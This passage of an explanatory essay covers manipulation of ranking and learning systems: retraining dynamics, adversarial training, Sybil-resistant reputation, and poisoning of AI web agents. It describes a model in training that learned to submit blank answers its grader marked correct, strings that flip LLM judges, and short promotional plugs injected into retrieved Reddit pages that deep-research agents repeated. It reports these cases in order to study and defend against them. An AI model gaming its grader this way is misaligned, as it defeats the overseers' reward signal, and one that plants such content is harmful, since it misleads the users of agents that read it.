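| Participants have caught up | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

Every update reduces the loss at first, but once participants have adapted, the loss averages 3 over the cycle. Ignoring the signal would give a loss of 1, and committing to a weight of 1/3 would give 0.56.

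A fixed point still exists when *k* = 9, at a weight of 0.40 and a loss of 0.60, but retraining moves away from it. Near the fixed point, a weight that is slightly too high leads to one that is too low, and each retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by about 2(1 − *β*), where *β* is the fixed-point weight. The distance shrinks only if *β* is above one half, which requires *k* to be below 4. Smaller updates can solve the problem. If the designer moves only halfway to the new regression weight each time, the weights for *k* = 9 go from 1 to 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40, and stay there.

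Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general condition for retraining to settle. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Manipulation fits the same framework. If *θ* stands for a rule's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once the rule is in use, retraining chooses

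**next *θ* = the *θ* with the smallest average loss on *D*(current *θ*)**

This process settles on a single rule if

***ε* < *c*/*L***

The sensitivity *ε* measures how much the data change when the rule changes. If two rules' parameters differ by one unit, moving the data points by at most *ε* on average can turn the first rule's data into the second's. The curvature *c* measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and *L* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the final rule by at most *εL*/*c*. If that ratio is one half, ten retrainings shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

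Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any part of the condition is missing. In one of their examples, a designer predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and the squared error is always 1, the maximum possible. Always predicting one half would reduce it to 0.25.

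The condition concerns how much the data change, regardless of anyone's motives. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, gives this as the main difference from models that start with participants' goals. A designer can therefore use the condition without knowing what participants want, but must assume that small changes to the rule have small effects on the data. That assumption may be false if many people start faking a signal at the same point.

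### Slow progress and late labels

Even when retraining settles on a rule that is optimal for the data it produces, that rule may be much worse than the best one the designer could have committed to at the start. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two rules are close if the data change only slightly when the rule changes.

They can be far apart in the school example. Suppose there is one family for each number of books from 1 to 200, and the school knows nothing about the price of books. It starts with a threshold of 101, and each year it adopts the threshold that would have worked best on the previous year's applicants. In the first year, 40 families apply with exactly 101 books, and 39 of them are unqualified. A threshold of 102 would have kept them all out, so the school adopts it, and the next year families buy one more book. The threshold rises by one each year until it reaches 120.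 By then, half the families exactly at the threshold are qualified, so raising it further no longer appears to reduce mistakes. After 19 years, the school still wrongly admits 20 of the 200 families, whereas a threshold of 140 would have made no mistakes from the start.

The school in this example learns every year who was qualified, but a lender has to wait for loans to fall due and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Until those labels arrive, the harm from a new trick accumulates. With *k* = 1, a lender that starts with the naive weight has a loss of 1 for as long as it lacks the data to retrain, compared with about 0.32 once retraining has settled. The fraudster in Kenya who took $30,000 in a day had finished long before any retraining could have helped. Retraining works better where labels arrive quickly, as with emails that users mark as spam. A designer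 who can retrain faster than participants adapt might stay in the favorable stages of the cycle, just after each update.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training needs only correctly labeled examples, because the designer produces the manipulation. It looks for the parameters *θ* that solve

**min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in *Δ* of ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]**

where *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, ℓ the loss, and *Δ* the set of changes an attacker could make. For photos, *Δ* often allows every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by up to 8, which people barely notice.

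*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made a multi-step version of this method standard. In each round of training, the software takes a batch of photos and adds a small random change to each. It calculates which way to adjust every pixel to increase the model's error, takes a small step in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After several such adjustments, it updates the model's parameters to reduce the error on the altered photos. Each step of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much as ordinary training.

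### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where no rule can be both highly accurate and robust. One strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each barely better than chance, but their average gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. An attacker can't change the strong feature much, but can make the average give the wrong label by shifting each weak feature slightly.

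The strong feature is right 95% of the time, so a rule that is right 99% of the time without an attack must get at least 80% of the remaining cases right, and in those cases it has to rely on the weak features. But an attacker can take a case where the strong feature is right and shift the weak ones so that it looks exactly like a case with the opposite label and a misleading strong feature. The rule then relies on the weak features and is wrong at least 80% of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. A rule that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Choosing between these rules is much like choosing how much weight to give an informative signal that is easy to fake.

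This example doesn't prove that the tradeoff is unavoidable for real data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that it is not intrinsic to image classification, because photos of different things are far enough apart for a model to be both accurate and robust, and that current training methods are to blame. In practice, models still pay a price. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists these results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories:

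| Model | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| The 2017 method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Top-ranked model | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The top-ranked model is nearly six percentage points less accurate on ordinary photos than the best ordinary models, which reach 99.5%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The loss seems to be only about one point if the model isn't compared with the best ordinary ones. Bunzel compared almost all of 186 robust models with normally trained models of the same or a similar design. Robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on ordinary photos, depending on the benchmark. The gap was largest on a dataset with 100 categories and smallest on CIFAR-10 with a weaker attack. Only two robust models were more accurate than their normally trained counterparts, and only slightly.

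Newer methods have improved both kinds of accuracy at once, although the gains reported in *Robust Alignment* (2026) are over earlier forms of adversarial training, not over ordinary training. Larger models and more data also help, but they require a great deal of computation. The top-ranked model on CIFAR-10 used 300 million synthetic images. The study behind it, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), estimated that matching human accuracy under attack would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. People label only about 90% of the attacked photos correctly, because the attack changes roughly one in ten so much that its original label no longer fits.

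### Paying to stop attacks nobody wants to make

Sellers, borrowers and applicants usually gain from only some of a model's mistakes, but the worst-case objective assumes an opponent who gains from all of them. A seller, for example, may want a cheap product to look expensive but has no reason to make an expensive one look cheap.

The difference matters in the school example. Suppose the school assumes that an opponent will add or remove up to 39 books from any family's count, whichever causes a mistake. With any threshold from 62 to 140, the school would then expect to misjudge 78 of the 200 families, so book counts seem nearly useless. But qualified families have no reason to hide their books. If every family wants to get in, the school makes no mistakes with a threshold of 140.

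In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) used CIFAR-10 to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to expect the worst from attackers. An adversarially trained model classified 79.8% of unaltered photos correctly, compared with 93.1% for a normally trained one. Its accuracy was 45.5% against an attacker who would accept any wrong label, but averaged 69.9% against attackers who wanted one particular wrong label for each category. Much of the training had therefore gone into blocking attacks that this second group had no reason to make.

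As an alternative to adversarial training, Ehrenberg and colleagues propose listing the goals an opponent might have and training the model against the worst of them. This becomes adversarial training if the list includes every possible goal, and ordinary training if the list is empty. They found that a well-chosen list protected much better against self-interested opponents than adversarial training did, and usually gave better accuracy on unaltered photos. The model remains exposed if the list omits the opponent's real goal, though they describe this risk as often manageable.

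### AI graders that accepted empty answers

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers during training. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and the other model's response, and labels the response correct or incorrect. The model in training responds to the grader's proxy much as a seller or a borrower would, although it isn't an outsider.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that when one of their training runs collapsed, the model had stopped solving problems and was answering with phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader kept marking correct. They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and a single colon, on several graders and five sets of questions. On average, GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 did so 80.6% of the time.

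To train a more resistant grader, they took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 grading examples and had a language model write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restated the task, and labeled it incorrect. None of these sentences matched the ten test responses. They added the new examples to the original 160,000 and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on all of them. The table compares the retrained model with the same model before grading training and after training on the original examples alone. The last two columns show accuracy on ordinary grading tests.

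| Grader | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grading training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Original examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| With 20,000 openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

Ordinary training in grading brought most of the improvement, and the added examples removed most of the remaining vulnerability. They had little effect on normal grading, which became slightly worse on one test and better on the other. This makes sense, because the grader loses no useful information by learning to ignore an opening sentence that contains no answer.

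Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, later tested Zhao and colleagues' retrained grader on new tricks. They used other models' next-word predictions to find hundreds of short strings that could turn a "no" into a "yes". At least one of these strings fooled the retrained grader on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset, while the original ten fooled it on almost none. Having more strings gave the attack more chances to succeed, so these rates aren't comparable with the averages in the table. None of the strings worked when Li and colleagues added them to a full but incorrect solution instead of submitting them alone.

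They also retrained graders on the strings they had found, and the results depended heavily on which strings they chose. For a grader called Omni-Judge, strings found with unrelated models succeeded on 30% of questions before retraining. That rate fell to 4% after training on ten strings chosen to cover nine types of trick, but rose to 98% after training on the ten strings that had worked on the most questions. The 4% figure comes from a single training run, but the contrast suggests that retraining only on the most common attacks can make a grader more vulnerable.

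The best evidence for retraining graders comes from using retrained graders to train other models. Li and colleagues ran ten training runs on mathematics problems with an ordinary grader and ten with a retrained one. The ordinary grader wrongly accepted at least 200 of 8,000 answers in five of its runs, while the retrained grader did so in none. The average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42. Most of the answers that the ordinary grader wrongly accepted were blank. The model in training had found this trick by itself, and the retrained grader almost always rejected blank answers.

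### Retrained search and reward models

Search engines and AI assistants use rerankers, models that sort candidate pages by how well they answer a query. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training a reranker against one kind of manipulation protects it against others. In one attack, they made small spelling and word changes to an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. In another, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and checked whether the passage's score went up.

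| Reranker trained against | Small edits succeed (average edits needed) | Inserted sentence succeeds | Ordinary ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% (122) | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Small edits | 75.6% (270) | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Several kinds combined | 80.8% (273) | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training against one attack did not help against the other, so a designer has to anticipate each kind of manipulation separately. Unlike the image models, the retrained rerankers were slightly better at their ordinary task, probably because misspellings and stray sentences carry no information about relevance, whereas the image models had to give up features that helped them.

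The combined reranker still failed against most small-edit attacks, partly because Tamber and colleagues gave attackers up to 512 rounds of editing and 256 candidate texts per round. But the training made manipulation harder even where it didn't prevent it, since attackers needed more than twice as many edits on average.

Tamber and colleagues applied the same combined training to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Language models trained with these reward models drifted less from their original behavior, which suggests that they exploited the scores less. An AI judge comparing answers preferred theirs about 46% of the time and those of models trained with ordinary reward models 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest tied.

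## Scoring sources by reputation

The retrained rerankers judged each passage by its text alone. A designer can also consider who supplied the text. Anyone can write a convincing page in minutes, but building a record of accurate articles, completed sales or links from respected sites may take years. Source reputation is a trust score based on such a record, and the designer uses it to weight whatever the source supplies next. Search engines and marketplaces have done this for decades, and AI assistants that read the web now do it too.

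In the recurring model, a hard-to-fake record has a low manipulability *k*, so a good reputation score should get far more weight than the text of a page. This holds only if outsiders can't easily create, buy or borrow a reputation.

### PageRank and TrustRank

PageRank, which Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin described with two colleagues in 1998, treats each link as an endorsement. In a web of *N* pages, the score *r* of a page *p* is

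***r*(*p*) = 0.85 × [sum of *r*(*q*)/*ω*(*q*) over all pages *q* that link to *p*] + 0.15/*N***

where *ω*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. Imagine a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. PageRank is the share of time this reader spends on each page. Because of the random jumps, every page has some score to pass on, including pages that a spammer created a minute ago. A link farm is a group of pages that exist only to pass their scores to a target.

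*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) limits the reader's jumps to pages that a human expert has approved. The expert checks a small set of pages, called seeds. Each page then passes on 85% of its trust, split equally among its links, so trust fades with distance from the seeds. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

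Suppose a web has five pages. Page A is the seed, B is another honest page, and the two link to each other. S is a spam page with a link farm of two pages, F1 and F2. Both link to S, and S links back to both.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| B (honest) | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| S (spam) | 0.29 | 0 |
| F1 (farm) | 0.15 | 0 |
| F2 (farm) | 0.15 | 0 |

With no links to it, S would have a PageRank of 0.03. The farm raises this to 0.29, which puts S in first place. Under TrustRank, the farm has no score to pass on, because no path leads to it from A.

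Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled as of August 2003. To find useful seeds, they ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from them and took the top 25,000. Many of the highest-ranked sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory to make their sites look like hubs. The researchers kept about 7,900 sites that appeared in a major directory, checked 1,250 of them by hand and accepted 178. Each accepted site had an identifiable organization behind it, such as a university, a government body or a company.

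They then judged a sample of 1,000 sites, of which 613 were good, 135 were spam and the rest were unusable. To compare the two methods, they sorted all the sites by each method's score and divided each list into 20 groups, with the top 86 sites in the first group and the next 665 in the second. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in PageRank's second group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. TrustRank's first five groups contained virtually no spam. TrustRank moved the spam sites in PageRank's second group down seven groups on average.

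TrustRank was less useful further down the list. If a search engine had kept only the first ten groups, it would have lost 45% of the good sites in the sample, and 86% of the sampled sites it kept would have been good, barely more than the 82% in the whole sample. A search engine can tolerate that loss for the same reason that it can tolerate some secrecy. The test also provides little evidence about strategic error, because AltaVista had crawled these sites before the method was published, when spammers did not yet have a reason to seek links from trusted sites.

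### False identities

A link farm is a form of Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities to gain influence meant for separate parties. John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the attack in a 2002 paper, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having about the same computing power.

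Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can withstand false identities. A function is symmetric if, like PageRank, it uses only the pattern of links or ratings, so that renaming the participants doesn't change their scores.

A symmetric scoring function is vulnerable because a spammer could copy every page on the web, along with all the links between them. The copy of the top-ranked page would have the same pattern of links as the original, so the function would have to give both the same score, and the spammer would own a page tied for first place. An attacker rarely needs to copy the whole web. Loiseau (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, which holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

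The designer therefore has to treat some participants as special from the start, as TrustRank does with its seeds, but that isn't enough. Suppose B, in the five-page example, sells S a link. B now passes half of its outgoing trust, about 0.08, to S. Without its farm, S would stay at 0.08, well below A and B. With the farm, S sends this trust to F1 and F2, which send most of it back, and the cycle repeats. The circular links multiply whatever trust comes in by 3.6, so S, the spam page, ends up with 0.31, more than B (0.20) and the seed page A (0.23). On the real web, B might have a hundred links and pass much less trust through each, but the farm would still multiply what it received.

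Two other methods stop this multiplication. The first treats each link as a pipe with a fixed capacity and scores each page by the greatest flow that can reach it from the seed. All of S's false pages lie behind the one pipe from B, so S can't score more than that pipe can carry, however many pages it adds. Loiseau's slides call this value-sybilproof, meaning that false identities can't raise the attacker's score. They can still help the attacker overtake others. Suppose the seed has pipes of capacity 3 to page V and 2 to page W, and V has a pipe of capacity 2 to W. V scores 3 and W scores 4. If V cuts its link to W, W's score falls to 2 and V moves ahead.

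The second method, PathRank, scores a page by the shortest path to it from the seed. A page V can't shorten its own path by creating false pages. Cutting its links doesn't help either, because any page whose shortest path runs through V is already further away than V. V therefore can't use either tactic to raise its score or its rank. However, PathRank ignores a lot of information. If all links are equally strong, a page with a thousand links from good sites scores no better than a page with one link from a site at the same distance.

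Trusted starting points also make a system less open, because somebody has to choose them. The TrustRank researchers filtered out sites that weren't in a major directory or had no organization behind them. When they judged their sample, they had to leave out 43 sites they couldn't evaluate, mostly East Asian sites with no English translation. A seed set chosen the same way would favor the institutions and languages its checkers know.

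In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares the field to cryptography before it had a theory of security, because many designers have relied on keeping their algorithms secret or on avoiding high stakes. He proposes a system with a proven guarantee against manipulation under very pessimistic assumptions.

### What honest newcomers pay

False identities also let people escape a bad reputation. A seller with terrible reviews can open a new account, and nobody can tell this seller from a real newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how this affects cooperation among strangers who meet at random.

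In their model, an honest deal is worth 1 to each side. Someone who cheats an honest partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. If people can't change their names, they can punish cheats by refusing to cooperate with them, and everyone stays honest. If new names are free and newcomers get full trust, a cheat can use a new name for every deal and earn 2 each time.

The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have a record. Suppose a newcomer must accept being cheated in the first deal. Someone who then cheats in the second deal and starts again under a new name earns −1 and then 2, an average of 0.5 per deal. An honest veteran earns 1 per deal, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. But each honest newcomer also loses 2 compared with fair treatment, while the veteran on the other side gains only 1, for a net loss of 1.

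If nobody ever makes a mistake, a community can trust newcomers except when a veteran has just cheated and might be returning under a new name. But Friedman and Resnick prove that with a small but steady rate of mistakes or malice, no arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers does. They describe an online support group for parents of premature babies that began checking whether people really were such parents after a girl had posed as a member for months. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

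Entry fees also make a fresh start expensive, and the money isn't wasted, but they exclude people who can't afford them or would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick instead propose an authority that gives each person one anonymous, irreplaceable identifier for each community. The community could then fully trust newcomers from the start, because nobody could rejoin under a new identifier. This proposal depends on the central authority that Douceur thought necessary.

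Ranking search results by reputation puts unknown sources at a similar disadvantage. Suppose a search engine averages a page's apparent quality with its site's reputation. In an example with invented numbers, a specialist's correct article on a new blog gets 1 for quality and 0.1 for reputation, an average of 0.55. A mistaken article in a well-known newspaper gets 0.4 and 0.9, an average of 0.65, and ranks higher. Readers then see the newspaper first and link to it, which increases its lead.

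In the TrustRank data, more than 13 million of the 31 million sites, or 43%, had no incoming links. Unless they were seeds, these sites all got a trust score of zero, whether they were good or not. Gyöngyi and colleagues didn't consider this critical because PageRank already put such sites at the bottom, but that means both methods fail the same honest new sites.

### Buying, renting and stealing a reputation

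A manipulator who doesn't have time to build a reputation can exploit someone else's. Google's spam policies prohibit many ways of doing this, including paying for links with money or free products, posting links in comments and forums on respectable sites, and hacking those sites to add pages. They also prohibit buying expired domain names to benefit from any trust the previous owner earned, as in Google's example of casino content on a former elementary school's site.

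The Hairpin, a popular website run by women, stopped publishing in 2018, and its domain expired in 2023. According to Search Engine Journal, the new owner filled the site with AI-generated content, replaced the original writers' names with invented male ones, and admitted to *Wired* that he had bought the domain for its reputation. By March 2024, Google had removed the site from its index.

Some spammers get links by deception. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, but also contain hidden links to spam. Owners of honest sites link to the manuals without knowing that their links also pass trust on to the spam.

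Once reputations are for sale, the protection they give depends on their price, not on how long they took to build. If a designer chooses the best weight for a *k* of 0.1, and a market in links and domains then raises *k* to 1, the loss rises from 0.07 to 0.59, about twice what it would have been if the designer had known about the market.

### Google's site reputation policy

Large publishers can also rent out their reputations. Google generally assumes a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain, so a page of coupons or casino reviews can rank better on a newspaper's site than it would on its own. The search industry calls this "parasite SEO". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "site reputation abuse" and another on expired domains.

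Human reviewers began enforcing the policy that May, without automatic detection. A site that breaks the policy can get a manual action, which lowers the offending pages in search results but doesn't affect the rest of the site. At first, publishers could avoid this by supervising the outside content. Google removed that exception in November 2024. It argued that a page placed to exploit a site's ranking does so no matter who oversees it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Defends Parasite SEO Crackdown As EU Opens Investigation* reports that Google penalized *Forbes*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Time* and CNN that month.

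Publishers complained that Google was punishing them for an ordinary source of income. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology companies. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) explains that the Commission was examining whether Google treated publishers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission thought the policy affected "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money. Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) cites one critic who accused the Commission of protecting the income that big publishers earn from spam while ignoring thousands of independent sites that had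 lost their traffic to changes in Google's algorithm.

In May 2026, Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reported that Google had proposed a compromise to avoid a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. On August 28, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that manual actions under the policy would stop affecting searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The change took effect two days later. Manual actions still lower a page's ranking in searches made elsewhere, so a penalized page can now rank lower in New York than in Dublin.

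Google may classify a rented section of a site as separate from its host site. It then stops assuming that the section is as good as the rest of the site, and its systems gradually learn to rank the two independently. A casino page on a newspaper's site would eventually compete with other casino pages on its own merits.

In principle, separation is the more accurate remedy, because it stops Google from judging the page by its host's reputation and doesn't rank the page lower than it deserves, but it deters less. Suppose a page would get 10 visits a day by itself and gets 100 on a newspaper's site. If Google separates it after 60 days, the publisher has gained 5,400 visits and simply goes back to 10 a day. Google also says that a separated section doesn't lose its host's ranking signals immediately, so the gain could last longer.

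Both remedies depend on distinguishing a rented page from a real part of the site. Google's reviewers consider whether the page matches the site's design and standards, whether someone takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Google says its reviewers would probably accept a coupon section that a newspaper curates with a partner and links to from its home page. It says they would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils that a business publication had copied from a marketplace and left out of its menus. These criteria are sensible, but a publisher can satisfy several of them by changing a page's layout and naming an editor, which takes much less effort than earning a reputation.

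A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor its replacement, according to Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe*. The Commission had aimed to finish its investigation within 12 months, by November 2026. Google did not say in August that the case was over, and PPC Land noted that the company had changed its policy without a formal finding against it. Google has also begun offering some publishers mediation if they dispute a decision.

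## Provenance and source weighting in AI systems that read the web

Google's reviewers had to decide whether a page deserved the reputation of the site that hosted it. Developers of AI assistants face the same question about every page their systems read, usually without reviewers. An assistant merges pages into one answer instead of listing them for readers to compare, as a search engine does, so a false page can affect what readers believe even if they never see it.

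Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt of a language model, which uses them to write its answer. Basic RAG searches a fixed collection once. A deep-research agent splits a question into parts, searches the live web over several rounds, and writes a long report with citations.

Developers can use information about sources to leave distrusted sites out of the training data, block or reorder pages at the search stage, give some retrieved pages more weight than others, and cite sources in the answer so that readers can check them. Citations alone are a weak defense. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study of the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, in which the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims.

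### Pages that keep coming back

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that a deep-research agent may run dozens of searches for one question, but the searches often lead to the same few pages, so a single page can still matter. The Cornell Tech researchers tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as antivirus software and places for brunch. Sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved.

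On some topics, people who have had the same problem write most of the useful material, and a popular thread matches almost any wording of the question. STORM retrieved 48 user-written pages that each came up for at least two questions about canceling a Comcast subscription. It retrieved only one such page for weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities dominate those results.

Anyone can comment on a Reddit thread. A manipulator who finds a thread that keeps appearing in search results can add a recommendation there without knowing what users will ask or how the agent will search. The comment benefits from the thread's ranking, much as a casino page in rented space on a newspaper's website benefits from the newspaper's ranking.

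To test this without misleading real users, the researchers placed their own software between the agents and the search engine. Only when a search returned a chosen page did the software add a short plug for a fictional product or business to the text the agent received. The real page stayed the same. In the main test, the software added about 13 words to the search snippet of one page per topic.

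| Agent | Runs that returned the altered page | Reports that cited it | Reports that named the fictional entity | Same, counting only runs that returned the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's detailed results, the figures in the last column, 38% to 51%, are the share of reports that named the entity in runs where a search returned the page. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%. The paper's abstract describes the 38% to 51% figures differently, as the share of reports that cited the added text.

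Co-STORM was easy to influence because it stored every snippet as evidence, while OmniThink kept only the passages closest to each section's subject. The topic also mattered. When a search returned the altered page, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside-assistance service, depending on the agent, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency investment. Even when the agents received whole Reddit threads, so that the added text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, 30% to 53% of reports still named the entity if a search returned an altered thread.

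All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be less likely to accept false content. The researchers could not test commercial agents without putting false content on the live web, but they did count how often two of them cited user-written sites. These sites received 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so commercial systems may differ widely in their exposure.

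After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of subreddits on medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks on their forums. The researchers then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

### Blocking and screening

The simplest defense is to block user-written sites. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the agent did not search for replacements. An AI judge's rating of the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

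These losses are small, but the researchers caution that the ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes. A report on canceling a subscription could omit the only account of what worked and still read just as well. Blocking also misses hacked sites and smaller forums that aren't on the list.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect the added text by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a passage is to a language model. This method catches some older attacks that used garbled strings of words. But the added text in this case was more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that rejected high-perplexity text would have removed real users' comments and kept the advertising. They estimated that having a language model screen every retrieved page would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls, but they did not estimate how much manipulation the screening would catch.

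The third defense was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Manipulated reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 for similarity to clean reports on the same question, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against one another. One extra recommendation changes too little of a report to stand out.

### When there is nothing to compare

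In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. According to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claims within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude was the only leading chatbot to resist.

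Germain had chosen a subject with no competing pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the graph of Google searches for it is a flat line. Researchers call a topic with little reliable material a data void. An assistant can reject a false page by majority if nine accurate pages contradict it, but not if the false page is the only one. Reputation scores don't help much either, since a ranking can only put the best available page first, and in a data void that page may be terrible.

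An assistant could decline to answer until it finds, say, three independent sources. That would have stopped Germain, but it would also block true answers about small towns, rare diseases and new companies, which may have only one good page about them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) counts nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the sites' real audience was AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), the project's researchers described this intent only as potential.

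Two studies from spring 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether the pro-Russian Pravda network had succeeded in getting chatbots to repeat its claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time and debunked them 48.22% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, academic researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed.

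The academic researchers criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They found that nearly all citations of Pravda sites came in answers to questions about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered. They argue that if the network had changed the models more broadly, its sites should have come up across all kinds of questions. They conclude that data voids explain the results better than grooming does.

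But these explanations are compatible. A propagandist who publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, and may do so deliberately. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states target these voids. The academic study is good evidence against a broad influence on chatbots, but it does little to show whether someone planted the obscure claims for chatbots to find.

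The evidence on training data is thinner. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab also gave an open model from Meta the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a model doesn't necessarily learn text that is in the archive. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network had published most of its articles.

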